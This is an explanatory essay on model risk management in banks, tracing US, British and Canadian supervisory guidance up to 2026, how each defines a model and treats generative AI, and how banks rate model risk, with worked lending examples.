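# Model risk management in banking: what it covers, how it connects to enterprise risk management, and how AI strains it

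## How banks came to manage the risk of their models

Model risk management (MRM) is the set of policies, people and tests a bank uses to limit the harm its quantitative models can do. A model is, roughly, a method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into an estimate. A large bank may use thousands of models, and the people who act on the estimates often did not build the models. Model risk is the potential for harm from a wrong estimate, or from a sound one used for a purpose it cannot serve. Either can lead the bank to lend to the wrong customers, misstate its profits or hold too little money against its losses.

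### What banks use models for

Lending is the most familiar case. When someone applies for a credit card, a scoring model uses the applicant's income, debts and repayment history to estimate the probability of default, meaning failure to repay. The bank rejects applicants whose probability is above a cut-off and sets an interest rate for the rest. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, noted at a 2006 workshop that banks had long judged borrowers this way and were increasingly using the same kind of model to measure the risk of whole loan portfolios.

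Trading desks use models to estimate prices that no market quotes. For example, a contract might pay out if interest rates rise above a set level within the next ten years. Its value today depends on how volatile rates will be over that period, which the bank has to assume. The OCC's *Model Validation* (2000), a bulletin to national banks, warns that a modest change in the assumed volatility can raise a position's estimated value or reduce the measured exposure, and that senior managers will generally not notice. A trader might make such a change to hide losses.

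Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its shareholders and absorbs losses before depositors suffer any. To work out how much capital it needs, a bank starts by estimating its losses. The expected loss on a loan is the probability of default, times the share of the debt the bank would fail to recover, times the amount owed. A $300,000 mortgage with a 1% probability of default and a 20% loss on default has an expected loss of $600. Across 100,000 such mortgages, that comes to $60 million. If the true probability of default is 2%, the correct figure is $120 million, and the bank has also misjudged how much capital a bad year would consume. Some banks have their supervisor's permission to use their own models to calculate the capital they must hold by law.

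A fraud detection model compares the amount, place and time of each card payment with the customer's habits and scores the payment within a fraction of a second. The bank blocks payments that score above a set threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more fraud but also blocks more legitimate payments.

Many fraud models use machine learning, in which a computer learns from examples how inputs relate to outputs instead of following a rule that a person wrote. Generative AI produces text, code, images or other content. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to take a series of actions toward a goal, such as looking up an account and then issuing a refund. Some recent US documents use "Super Intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence. The OCC (2026) switched to the new term in a framework for bank examiners published in November, following an executive order issued the previous month.

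### Who answers for risk in a bank

Besides the risks of its models, a bank must manage many others, such as borrowers defaulting, markets falling, depositors withdrawing their money and computer systems failing. Enterprise risk management (ERM) means managing all of these risks together under one governance structure. The board of directors sets the bank's risk appetite, which is how much risk of each kind the bank will accept. The board may express part of it as limits, for instance on the losses that credit cards could cause in a severe recession. The chief risk officer, a senior executive, runs the department that measures risks against these limits and tells the board when the bank comes close to one.

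Banks usually divide duties among three lines of defence. The business that takes a risk is accountable for it, an independent risk function challenges that business, and internal audit examines whether both are doing their jobs. For the fraud model, the payments business owns the model and is accountable for its performance. Specialists in the risk function test it and can restrict its use. Auditors check whether the testing took place, whether it was on time, and whether the testers had the skill and independence to report bad news, but they do not repeat the tests.

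US regulators described much the same split for models in 2011. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the version that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation later adopted, divides roles into ownership, controls and compliance, with internal audit assessing the whole. The board is ultimately responsible, and its members should ensure that model risk stays within their tolerance.

### The guidance, from 2000 to 2026

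Supervisors began with models for particular products. In 1997 the OCC issued examination guidance on credit scoring, and in May 2000 it issued a bulletin on models in general, based partly on what examiners had found. In several banks, decision makers had relied on wrong estimates of price or exposure, or had read too much into a model's results, and had damaged the bank's profits and reputation. In many more, only luck had prevented large losses. The OCC already called this problem "model risk". To address it, the OCC wanted banks to validate their models, which meant having people as independent as possible from the builders assess whether a model worked as intended. It also wanted a catalogue of models, a formal sign-off before any model went into use, and controls over later changes to the code. The FDIC (2005) still described this bulletin as the primary source of formal guidance on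 model governance.

In 2000 the OCC predicted that models would come to guide how whole banks managed risk and allocated capital. They did, and the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 showed how much could go wrong. Banks, investors and credit rating agencies had valued securities made from home loans with models that were fitted largely to years of rising house prices and gave little weight to a nationwide fall. When prices did fall nationwide, securities with the highest ratings lost much of their value. Checking the arithmetic of any one model would probably not have prevented this, because many institutions shared the same faulty assumption and people trusted the results too much.

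The Federal Reserve and the OCC jointly issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* in April 2011, the Fed as SR 11-7 and the OCC as Bulletin 2011-12. It replaced the OCC's bulletin of 2000. Validation remained central, but the regulators now wanted banks to manage a model from its design to its daily use, and to assess the risk of all their models together as well as individually. Their guiding principle was "effective challenge", critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. The FDIC adopted the guidance in 2017, though it did not expect it to apply to banks with under $1 billion in assets unless their use of models was significant, complex or unusually risky.

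The approach spread abroad. In Canada, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) had a guideline on model risk for deposit-taking institutions by 2017. The revised version began as a draft in November 2023, according to the letter accompanying it. The final text, OSFI's *Guideline E-23* (2025), covers every federally regulated financial institution, including insurers and branches of foreign banks. It ties model risk management closely to ERM, since an institution's framework for model risk should fit into its broader governance and reflect its appetite for that risk. Like the American texts, it divides a model into components for inputs, processing and reporting results, a division the OCC made in 2000 and the US regulators kept in 2011.

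Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out its general principles for model risk in *SS1/23* (2023). The five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to mitigate the remaining risk. The authority wants banks to treat model risk as a discipline in its own right. It addresses the principles to firms with permission to use internal models for regulatory capital, but within those firms they apply to every model that informs a business decision, including models bought from vendors. The authority's *LIAF01/26* (2026), a set of minor amendments from April, clarified that meeting the principles is not a condition for getting that permission, and gave newly approved firms 12 months to comply. It also told firms with internal models to assess their stress-testing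 models, which estimate losses in a hypothetical crisis, against the same principles.

On 17 April 2026 the three US federal agencies replaced the 2011 guidance with a shorter text, which they issued in parallel releases, including the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They cited fifteen years of supervisory experience and comments from the industry, and emphasised fitting the effort to the risk. The OCC also rescinded its 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, its examiners' handbook on models and a 2021 statement on models in anti-money-laundering systems, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

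The tone also changed. In 2011 the regulators wrote that banks "should maintain" a firm-wide register of their models, whereas in 2026 they described keeping one as "common industry practice".

| Text | Issued | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OCC Bulletin 2000-16 (US) | 30 May 2000 | Ended in April 2011 |
| SR 11-7 and OCC Bulletin 2011-12 (US) | 4 April 2011 | Ended on 17 April 2026 |
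| SS1/23 (UK) | 17 May 2023 | In effect since 17 May 2024, with a clarification in April 2026 |
| Guideline E-23, revised (Canada) | 11 September 2025 | Takes effect on 1 May 2027 |
| SR 26-2 and OCC Bulletin 2026-13 (US) | 17 April 2026 | Current, but not for generative AI or agents |

### What the 2026 guidance obliges a US bank to do

SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance, does not by itself oblige a bank to do anything, because supervisory guidance in the United States does not have the force of law. The FDIC wrote that principle into its regulations in 2021 with *Role of Supervisory Guidance*. In practice the distinction was less clear, because the 2011 text lists many things that banks "should" do and refers to "supervisory expectations", which gave examiners a standard to judge a bank against. The Government Accountability Office, the audit office of Congress, concluded in *Applicability of the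 Congressional Review Act to Supervision and Regulation Letter 11-7* (2019) that SR 11-7 counted as a rule for the purposes of the statute that lets Congress review and overturn new agency rules.

The agencies tried to settle the matter in 2026. They state that the new guidance sets no enforceable standards and that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". In its notice to banks, *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), the FDIC qualifies this by stating that non-compliance "alone" will not. Under a footnote in the guidance, supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on "unsafe or unsound practices", that stem from poor management of model risk. An examiner therefore cannot fault a bank for skipping a step in the guidance unless the omission leads to such a violation or practice. Some steps may also be compulsory under other rules.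 When the FDIC adopted the 2011 text, it pointed out that the capital rules for banks using advanced internal models contained their own explicit validation requirements. A bank that ignores such a requirement breaks the law whatever the guidance contains.

The guidance is also aimed at fewer banks than its predecessor. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets, thirty times the FDIC's earlier figure. A smaller bank may still fall within the guidance if its models are numerous and complex, or if its business goes beyond traditional community banking. For example, the guidance might well cover a $5 billion bank that lends nationwide through an app and uses a complex model to decide each loan, though it would not normally cover a bank of the same size that makes local mortgages.

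The footnote's reach depends on the meaning of "unsafe or unsound practice", which two of the three agencies redefined four months later. The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) summarises a joint rule with the FDIC, under which a practice qualifies only if it departs from generally accepted standards of prudent operation and meets one of three conditions. It must have already materially harmed the bank's financial condition, be likely to do so if it continues, or be likely to present a material risk of loss to the fund that insures deposits. Merely possible harm is not enough, whereas courts had often relied on a looser formula from 1966 based on a practice's "possible consequences". In 2000 the OCC considered using unvalidated models to manage a bank's risks potentially unsafe and unsound in itself. That position is now much harder to maintain unless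 the models matter enough to threaten the bank's finances.

Examiners can also issue a "matter requiring attention", a milder sanction than formal enforcement that requires a bank to correct a problem. To issue one, they must show that material financial harm "could reasonably be expected" or that the bank has violated a banking-related law. Lesser concerns are "supervisory observations", which the bank may decline to act on. A missing validation report for a small marketing model would probably be an observation, while a faulty model that understates losses on a large mortgage book could lead to enforcement. The agencies set a lower threshold for material harm at banks that are larger, more complex or otherwise riskier, so the largest users of models benefit least from the change.

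The rule matters for MRM because much of the practice consists of policies, processes and documentation, which the agencies want examiners to rank below material financial risk. Some commenters on the proposal objected that weak procedures are an early sign of financial trouble, and that the 2008 crisis showed how quickly banks' products outpace regulation. The OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) replies that these commenters did not demonstrate the link between weak procedures and financial trouble, and that supervisory experience does not support it. The objection has some weight for models, because a bad model can look fine until conditions change, and until then a poor validation record may be the only visible sign of a problem.

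The relief also has limits, several of which the law firm Crowell & Moring lists in *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026). The rule, in force since 2 November 2026, does not bind the Federal Reserve, which has adopted a similar standard only through guidance and could drop it more easily. State supervisors such as New York's have not changed their approach. The older, looser definition still applies to individual directors and officers, and examiners can still lower a bank's management rating over a series of observations. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October 2026 the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged the regulators to scrap the higher bar for criticism, arguing that it could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with risks from AI.

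## What counts as a model

Before a bank can manage model risk, it has to decide which of its tools are models. A tool it leaves out may go into use without any independent test. The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Statement on Model Risk Management for Bank Systems* (2021) acknowledges that no US statute or regulation defines "model", so banks have had to work from the wording of supervisory guidance.

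### The US definition before and after April 2026

The table compares the 2011 definition, as the FDIC adopted it, with the narrower one the Federal Reserve and the other agencies issued in 2026.

| Element | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of method | "quantitative method, system, or approach" | The same, but it must be "complex" |
| What it applies | Statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions | Statistical, economic or financial theories |
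| Output | "quantitative estimates" | The same |
| Inputs | May be qualitative or come from expert judgement | Only "input data" |
| Parts | Input, processing and reporting | Not listed |
| Exclusions | Methods with qualitative output, which still need "a rigorous control process" | Simple arithmetic; fixed rules and software with no such theory behind them; generative AI and agents |

The agencies do not explain how complex a method has to be to count as a model. They also treat complexity as increasing a model's risk, so a bank must consider it both when deciding whether a tool is a model and when deciding how much risk the tool carries. A very simple model still counted as a model under the 2011 definition, though it needed little attention, but it may fall outside the guidance entirely under the new one.

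Dropping mathematical theories from the definition affects tools that calculate without estimating anything about customers or markets. For example, an algorithm that plans the cheapest route for the vans that refill cash machines uses mathematics but hardly any statistics, economics or finance. A bank therefore had more reason to call it a model in 2011 than it does today.

The exclusion of rules and software applies only if no statistical, economic or financial theory underlies "their design or use". A rule that declines every applicant under 18 qualifies for the exclusion because it comes from the law. A set of rules that declines people with certain patterns of missed payments may not, if the bank chose the patterns by analysing which past borrowers had defaulted. Both are applied mechanically, so a bank has to know where a rule came from before it can classify it.

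A memo from the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), attributes the change to the breadth of the old text, which listed uses as general as informing business decisions. The firm thinks the agencies wanted to cover fewer tools and to reassure banks that had been unsure which ones counted. Another law firm, Davis Polk, quotes the agencies' wider aim "to reduce unnecessary burden". The new text probably covers fewer tools, but it doesn't define "complex", which leaves plenty of room for doubt about which ones count.

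### Why the agencies left out generative AI

A footnote to the 2026 definition excludes generative AI and agents from the guidance. The only reason the agencies give there is that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The principles still apply to "non-generative, non-agentic AI models". For any tool the guidance does not cover, the agencies say a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls.

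Ten days later, Bowman (2026), the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, explained the decision more fully in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*. She argued that supervisors had gradually stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose, and that fast-changing technologies may need a different approach. She described the new guidance as applying narrowly, to traditional models and "basic AI applications", which is a narrower scope than the footnote gives. A fraud detector that runs on a large neural network is not basic, but the guidance covers it because it is neither generative nor an agent.

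The agencies define neither "generative" nor "agentic", which will matter as banks mix techniques. A bank could train a network to predict the next item in customers' payment histories, much as a language model learns to predict the next word, and then use it only to score payments for fraud. The training method is generative but the use is not, and the footnote does not make clear which one determines whether the model counts as generative.

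Tools that only write text were probably already outside the guidance. The OCC observed in its 2021 handbook for examiners that some AI produces no quantitative estimates and might not meet the 2011 definition, even though its risks could be high. The exclusion therefore has the most effect on generative models that produce numbers, such as a language model that estimates a borrower's income.

The gap may be temporary. In April the OCC announced that the agencies would soon ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. Davis Polk expects guidance to follow, though the OCC has committed only to the request for information.

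### The British and Canadian definitions

Britain's definition of a model keeps the 2011 American wording for the method but allows the output to be qualitative as well as quantitative. During consultation, several banks asked the Prudential Regulation Authority to explain the difference. It replied in *PS6/23* (2023) that it wanted to include AI with qualitative output, such as systems that recommend products to customers. It also pointed out that other regulators, including Japan's, had broadened their definitions since 2011.

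The British definition does not name AI, but the principles apply "regardless of technology". Eleven respondents to the 2022 consultation commented on AI and machine learning. They broadly agreed that the principles were sufficient, but pointed to difficulties such as explaining a model's output. Most must have been thinking of machine learning as banks then used it, so their answers are weak evidence that the principles suit today's language models.

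British banks should also consider applying the relevant parts of their model risk framework to fixed sets of rules that are not models but are complex and materially affect business decisions. The authority's examples are electronic trading systems with many interdependent parts, which may themselves be models, and systems for detecting financial crime. Several respondents feared that this clause would bring in calculations that nobody had treated as models before.

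The guideline from OSFI, the Canadian supervisor, defines a model more broadly, as an application of assumptions or statistical techniques, "including AI/ML methods", that processes input data to generate results. The assumptions can be theoretical, empirical or based on judgement, and the results need not be numbers. The guideline's description of AI, quoted by the Canadian law firm Deeth Williams Wall (2026), lists content, recommendations and decisions among the possible outputs, so it includes generative models. The firm also notes that the previous guideline covered only quantitative estimates.

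When Canadian institutions complained that the definition was too broad, OSFI answered that it was "intentionally broad". A bank identifies all its models and records a few basic facts about each, such as its owner and risk rating. But models with negligible risk then stay out of the inventory and avoid most of the requirements.

### Seven hard cases

Regulators have ruled directly on few individual tools, so most entries in this table are interpretations of the definitions. A supervisor might disagree with some of them.

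| Tool | US, 2011 | US, 2026 | UK | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest spreadsheet | Probably out | Out | Out | Out, or negligible risk |
| Credit scorecard | In | In | In | In |
| Fixed money-laundering rules | Out if simple | Out, unless theory lies behind them | Out, but may need similar controls | Probably in |
| Machine-learned fraud detector | In | In | In | In |
| Back-testing software | Unclear | Depends on how it treats costs | Probably in | Probably in |
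| Language model that summarises calls | Out | Out | Probably in | In, perhaps with negligible risk |
| Language model that reads payslips | Probably in | Out, but the scorecard is in | In | In |

A spreadsheet that calculates 30 days' interest at 6% a year on a $300,000 mortgage multiplies a few numbers and gets $1,479, an exact answer that involves no estimate. Suppose the bank adapts the spreadsheet to forecast next year's interest from all its mortgages, assuming that 10% of customers will repay early. The forecast can be wrong even if every formula is right. The adapted spreadsheet would have counted as a model in 2011 and still does in Britain and Canada, but a US bank can now argue that the method is too simple to count. The file format does not matter, so a complicated pricing model built in a spreadsheet is still a model.

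A credit scorecard is a table of points that a clerk could add up by hand. It counts as a model if the points came from a statistical analysis of past borrowers. If a panel of experienced lenders chose the points instead, whether it counts depends on the definition. The 2011 definition explicitly allowed expert judgement as an input, and the British and Canadian definitions still do. The 2026 text has no such sentence, so a bank could argue that the panel's scorecard isn't a model because it isn't based on statistical or economic theory.

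Banks must watch for money laundering, and the simplest way is to flag every cash transaction above a fixed amount. In 2021 the US agencies wrote that a stand-alone, single-factor tool like this was probably not a model. They let each bank decide how to classify more elaborate systems. They also considered it prudent to test the thresholds periodically, whatever the bank called the system, because a badly chosen threshold misses criminals just as a bad model would. The agencies withdrew that statement in April 2026, but the new exclusion for fixed rules leads to much the same result for simple tools.

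The fraud detector is the easiest AI case to classify. It learned statistical patterns from past payments and produces a score, so it fits every definition of a model, and the American footnote confirms that this kind of AI still counts as one.

Back-testing software replays past market prices to show what a trading strategy would have earned. The strategy is usually a model, but banks may not think of the software as one. In *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting*, Yin, Miki and colleagues (2026) ran 15 strategies through five back-testing programs, using five years of prices for 180 large US companies. Without trading costs, all five programs agreed exactly. With costs, their results differed by less than 0.75 percentage points for 12 strategies, but by as much as 3.71 points, or about $37 million on a $1 billion portfolio, for those that traded most heavily. The choice of program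 never changed whether a strategy looked profitable.

Yin and colleagues examined three programs closely and found seven defects, including a default setting in one that silently divides the user's commission rate by 100. They note that the 2011 guidance does not mention such software, and that in practice institutions validate the strategy but not the simulator. Under the 2026 definition, whether the software counts as a model seems to depend on how it treats costs. A program that subtracts a fixed commission is doing arithmetic and falls outside the definition. One that estimates how far a large order would move the market price relies on financial theory and could fall inside it, although a hidden division by 100 would be equally harmful in both programs.

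A language model that summarises customers' calls produces text, so it fell outside the 2011 definition, and the footnote now explicitly excludes it. In Britain, it probably counts as a model if staff use the summaries to make business decisions, which the authority defines broadly enough to include everyday banking operations. Canadian institutions asked whether they could exempt low-risk uses of generative AI, such as summarising documents with ChatGPT, from the requirements for high-risk models. OSFI gave no blanket exemption and told them to rate the model according to how they used it.

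The last case combines an excluded tool with a covered one. A language model reads applicants' payslips and passes their monthly income to a scorecard. One payslip shows $4,200 for the month and $42,000 for the year so far. If the language model passes on the year-to-date figure, the scorecard will treat the applicant's income as ten times what it is and may approve a loan that the applicant cannot repay.

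The 2026 guidance covers the scorecard but not the language model. The quality of a model's inputs is part of its risk, so a validator can catch the error by comparing incomes with payslips. Someone who tested the scorecard only on old applications, in which staff had typed in the incomes, would miss it. Canada's position is clearer, because OSFI expects a review of a third party's model to include the "feeder models" that supply its inputs.

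### Should the boundary follow the technique or the use?

The US agencies define models mainly by technique, meaning how a tool works. The best argument for this comes from the Prudential Regulation Authority's account of how models differ from other calculations. An ordinary calculation needs a check that people have set it up and used it correctly. A model's output remains uncertain even when the software works perfectly, because it is based on a simplified picture of the world and limited observations. The bank must therefore also check that the assumptions are valid and that the model suits the decision. These checks require specialists, whose time would be wasted on spreadsheets that calculate interest. A definition based on technique is also fairly stable, because finding a new use for a tool doesn't change whether it counts as a model.

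There is a similar argument for excluding generative AI. A validator can compare predicted defaults with actual ones, but a call summary needs different tests because there is no single correct version to compare it with. The argument is weaker for the payslip reader, because anyone can check its figures against the payslips.

The agencies' own reason, novelty, is weaker. A technique's age doesn't show what can go wrong with it, and a language model's output has the same uncertainty that distinguishes models from arithmetic. The exclusion can also give banks a reason to make the wrong choice. If a bank replaces its scorecard with a language model that estimates each applicant's probability of default, the guidance's principles on validation and effective challenge no longer apply, although the new tool makes the same decisions and is harder to examine. Consumer lending laws would still apply.

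Technique is also becoming a less reliable way to identify what doesn't count as a model. The British authority observes that fixed rules and algorithms are growing so complex and statistical that a bank should question whether they suit important decisions.

The alternative is to decide what counts as a model by how a tool is used. A wrong figure harms a bank only through the decisions people or systems base on it, so on this view the bank should look first at what a tool does and what would happen if it failed. The OCC takes this approach in its examiner framework of November 2026, which deals mainly with generative AI and agents. The framework gives the example of a simple agent that follows fixed rules but can start transactions, which may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. It does not change the definition of a model, but it suggests that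 the OCC considers technical sophistication a poor guide to risk.

The obvious objection to defining models by their use is that the definition has no clear limit. Nearly every tool in a bank supports some decision. A computer failure that stopped all payments would be disastrous without involving a model, and software engineers, not model validators, are the right people to prevent it. Uses also change, and nobody may tell the model risk team. For example, a bank may introduce call summaries only for record-keeping, and staff may then start using them to settle complaints. Wide coverage can also discourage useful tools. The law firm Schulte Roth & Zabel reported industry concerns that applying the 2011 principles too mechanically could hold back the use of machine learning against money laundering.

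On balance, the hard cases support a broad definition followed by a quick sort by risk, which is roughly the Canadian arrangement. If a Canadian bank wrongly decides that its payslip reader carries negligible risk, the tool still has a named owner and a rating that someone can correct. If an American bank relies on the exclusion, it may have no record of the tool at all. The drawback of the broad definition is that banks must identify and rate many harmless tools, and Canadian institutions will not know how much work that takes until the guideline has been in effect for a while.

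### What a bank gains and loses when a tool falls outside

If a tool falls outside the guidance, a bank can start using it without validating it as a model, documenting it as one, or adding it to the model inventory. The bank can also change the tool without considering whether the change requires a new validation. This can save considerable time when the tool is a language model that its vendor updates every few months.

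Excluding a tool brings a bank little legal relief, because the 2026 guidance sets no enforceable standards even for the tools it covers. It mainly frees the bank from its own policies, where those require validation and approval for anything the bank classes as a model. A bank can still apply those requirements to excluded tools, and the payslip reader is a good candidate.

The bank loses a ready-made standard for excluded tools, so it has to decide for itself who should test them, how thoroughly, and who has the authority to stop their use. A commentator in American Banker objected that the agencies had left bankers to sort out many concerns about AI, especially AI agents, on their own. The same article cites a finding by Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, and MIT that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies leave significant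 gaps. The percentage is less alarming than it looks, because ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022 and there must have been few such lawsuits in 2021.

The bank is still responsible for an excluded tool. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, attributes the exclusion to technology that moves too fast for definitive guidance to be practical, and argues that banks still have to face the risks. Sullivan & Cromwell reach the same conclusion from the footnote, because excluded tools remain subject to the general expectations for risk management and governance.

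International banks benefit least from the American exclusion. If a group headquartered in Britain has permission to use internal models for capital, the British authority expects it to apply the principles to its overseas branches and subsidiaries too. That group's New York branch may have to treat its call summariser as a model even though the US guidance excludes it. From May 2027, the Toronto branch of an American bank will face a similar mismatch, because the Canadian guideline covers branches of foreign banks.

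## What model risk is and how banks rate it

Model risk is the potential for harm from a model that is wrong or from a sound model used for the wrong purpose. A bank cannot test all its models equally thoroughly, so it has to judge how much harm each one could do.

### Wrong models and misused ones

In their 2011 guidance, the OCC and the Federal Reserve warned that errors can enter a model at any point from its design to its installation in the bank's computers. The theory may be poor, the sample of past customers unrepresentative, or the input data faulty. In March 1997 the Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi announced that its New York derivatives unit had lost $83 million because a pricing model had overvalued a portfolio of interest rate contracts. Rama Cont recounts the case in *Model uncertainty and its impact on the pricing of derivative instruments* (2006).

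Misuse can do as much damage. Suppose a bank builds a scorecard from the records of its long-standing customers, and it predicts their defaults well. If the bank then uses it on strangers who apply through a comparison website, its predictions may be far too optimistic, even though the scorecard hasn't changed. A bank can also misuse a model without deciding to, by continuing to use it in the same way after customers or markets change.

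The distinction matters because a bank repairs or replaces a wrong model, but can keep a misused one and restrict how staff use it. The line is not always clear. One person could call a house price model fitted only to rising prices wrong, while another could call it sound for rising markets but misused in a falling one. Which description fits depends on what the model's builders wrote about its limits, which is one reason validators care about documentation.

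In either case, someone has to rely on the output. Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, a paper on engineering models, that even an unreliable model poses no risk beyond its development cost if nobody uses its results. The same model can therefore carry very different risks at different banks. In its handbook *Model Risk Framework for Medium-Sized and Small Banks* (2025), the industry association ProSight describes two banks that buy the same consumer credit model. One lets the model decide applications automatically, and a loan officer reviews only the borderline refusals. At the other, an officer reads every application and treats the model's output as one of ten equally weighted factors. An error in the model would do much more damage at the first bank.

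### Harm to the bank and harm to its customers

In 2011 the US regulators defined model risk as the potential for "adverse consequences", and their examples included damage to a bank's reputation. The 2026 definition from the Federal Reserve and the other agencies refers to "adverse financial consequences". The examples it names are all problems for the bank, namely financial loss, errors in financial statements and flawed financial or risk management decisions, "among other types of risk events".

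The narrower wording could leave out tools like the one Wells Fargo used to decide which struggling borrowers qualified for easier mortgage terms. That tool, which may have been too simple to count as a model under the 2026 definition, overestimated the attorneys' fees in borrowers' cases. In August 2018 the bank disclosed that about 625 customers had wrongly missed out on a loan modification, and that it had foreclosed on about 400 of them. It set aside $8 million for those affected, according to Fox Business' *Wells Fargo*. That is $12,800 per customer, and a small sum for one of the country's largest banks. Fortune (2018) reported that by November the count had grown to 870 customers and about 545 foreclosures. A bank that rated such a tool only by the likely cost to itself could easily decide that the tool deserved little attention.

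Some harm to customers also loses the bank money. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a commentary from a consultancy that sells advice on model risk, gives the examples of models that discriminate in lending or miss money laundering. These failures bring legal trouble, which costs money, so CRA advises banks to keep weighing non-financial consequences. The argument is weaker for harm that is lawful, cheap to compensate or never discovered. For example, a fraud model that wrongly blocks a traveller's only card may ruin the trip but cost the bank only a few dollars in fees.

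Canada's definition also refers to "adverse financial impact", although OSFI's examples include operational and reputational consequences. The more important difference is that OSFI lists customer impacts among the factors a bank can use to rate a model. The British principles do the same, according to the consultancy Forvis Mazars. A US bank can add customer harm to its own ratings, but the 2026 text does little to encourage this.

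### How the 2026 guidance builds a rating

The agencies start with a model's inherent risk, meaning how likely it is to be wrong because of how it is built. This risk rises with the model's complexity and the number and importance of its assumptions. Poor inputs and scarce data also raise it.

Banks then consider what depends on the model. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business decisions, and a bank can measure it in numbers, such as the size of the loan portfolio the model covers. Assessing purpose takes judgement. A model that helps the bank meet a regulatory requirement or manage its financial risks generally counts as riskier than one that does neither. Exposure and purpose together determine the model's materiality, and banks base the overall rating on both inherent risk and materiality.

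The table applies these steps to three invented models.

| Step | Business loan model | Newsletter model | Money-laundering detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it does | Predicts defaults from a few financial ratios | Neural network that picks which customers get an email about savings accounts | Machine-learned system that scores payments for suspicion |
| Inherent risk | Moderate | High | High |
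| Exposure | High: $1 billion of loans | Very low | Low, if measured by portfolio |
| Purpose | Managing financial risk | Marketing | Meeting a legal duty |
| Materiality | High | Immaterial | High |
| Oversight | Rigorous | Light | Rigorous |

The loan model uses a familiar statistical method and is built on plenty of data from past loans. Its main weakness is the assumption that future borrowers will resemble past ones. Because $1 billion depends on it, even a modest chance of error justifies thorough testing.

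The newsletter model is much more complex and harder to check, but its worst plausible failure is that customers ignore a batch of emails. The bank can simply record that the model exists, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material, such as the marketing team using the same scores to choose who receives a pre-approved loan.

According to the agencies, either exposure or purpose can make a model material. The money-laundering detector is material because of its purpose, since the law requires banks to look for money laundering. A bank that looked only at dollars might give it a low rating, because no portfolio depends on it. Its inherent risk is also high, because the bank has few confirmed cases to learn from and criminals change their methods.

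The agencies give no formula for combining these judgements and no set number of tiers. ProSight, writing under the 2011 guidance, suggests scoring a model from 0 to 5 on each of ten factors and adding the scores, with a discretionary adjustment of up to 5 points either way. Four of the factors concern how the bank uses the model and six concern the model itself. Adding the scores can give odd results. If the newsletter model scored 5 on all six factors about the model and 0 on the rest, it would total 30, while a loan model that scored 5 on all four factors about use and 1 on the rest would total only 26. ProSight's decision tree, which starts with a model's use and exposure, would probably put the newsletter model in the lowest tier without further scoring.

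These texts also use the word "inherent" differently. In the 2026 guidance, it refers to the model's construction. ProSight uses it for the model's role and exposure, and calls weaknesses in construction "intrinsic" risk. For OSFI, inherent risk covers both construction and impact, before the bank applies any controls.

OSFI wants banks to rate a model's risk before taking controls into account, and to use that rating to decide how often and how deeply to review the model, how much documentation it needs and who must approve it. The risk that remains after controls is useful for reports to senior managers, but OSFI doesn't expect it to determine oversight. This makes sense because a bank that rated its models after controls might relax testing of a high-risk model because earlier tests had gone well.

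The ratings go into the model inventory. ProSight recommends adding a model as soon as someone proposes it, and recording its owner, users, approved uses, limitations, input data sources, and the dates of its last and next validations. A bank with about $10 billion in assets typically has 20 to 40 models in its inventory, so a spreadsheet is enough at first. Measuring exposure may be the harder job. CRA expects it to take many banks significant effort, even though they believe they already know which models are material.

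### What a wrong forecast does to a loan book

Suppose the business loan model covers 10,000 loans of $100,000 each. It predicts that 2% of the borrowers will default this year, and the bank expects to lose 40% of each defaulted loan. The expected loss is $8 million, from 200 defaults at $40,000 each. If 2.6% default instead, the bank loses $10.4 million on 260 defaults. A validator would have to test whether the 60 extra defaults could be bad luck, but this example assumes that 2.6% is the true default rate.

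The error distorts several decisions:

- **Pricing.** To cover expected losses, the bank adds 0.80 percentage points to its interest rate when it needs 1.04. If it had planned a profit margin of 0.50 points, almost half of that margin disappears.
- **Approvals.** If the model understates every borrower's risk in the same proportion, a cut-off meant to exclude applicants with more than a 4% chance of default actually admits people with up to 5.2%.
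- **Limits.** If the board has capped expected losses on these loans at $9 million, the bank reports that it is within the limit when it has already breached it.
- **Provisions.** A bank that sets aside $8 million for the year's losses reports $2.4 million too much profit before tax.

The error also affects capital. Baviera (2020), in *The measure of model risk in credit capital requirements*, sets out the formula behind the international rules for banks that estimate their own default rates. Without its adjustment for the length of the loans, the capital needed per dollar lent is:

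L × Φ[(Φ⁻¹(p) + √ρ × 3.09) / √(1 − ρ)] − L × p

Here p is the probability of default, L is the share of the loan lost on default, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The correlation ρ describes how closely borrowers' fortunes move together, and banks calculate it from p using a formula in the rules. The value 3.09 corresponds to an economic year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse. The first part of the formula is the loss in such a year, and the last part subtracts the expected loss, which the bank should already have covered through its prices.

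| | Model's forecast | True rate |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of default | 2% | 2.6% |
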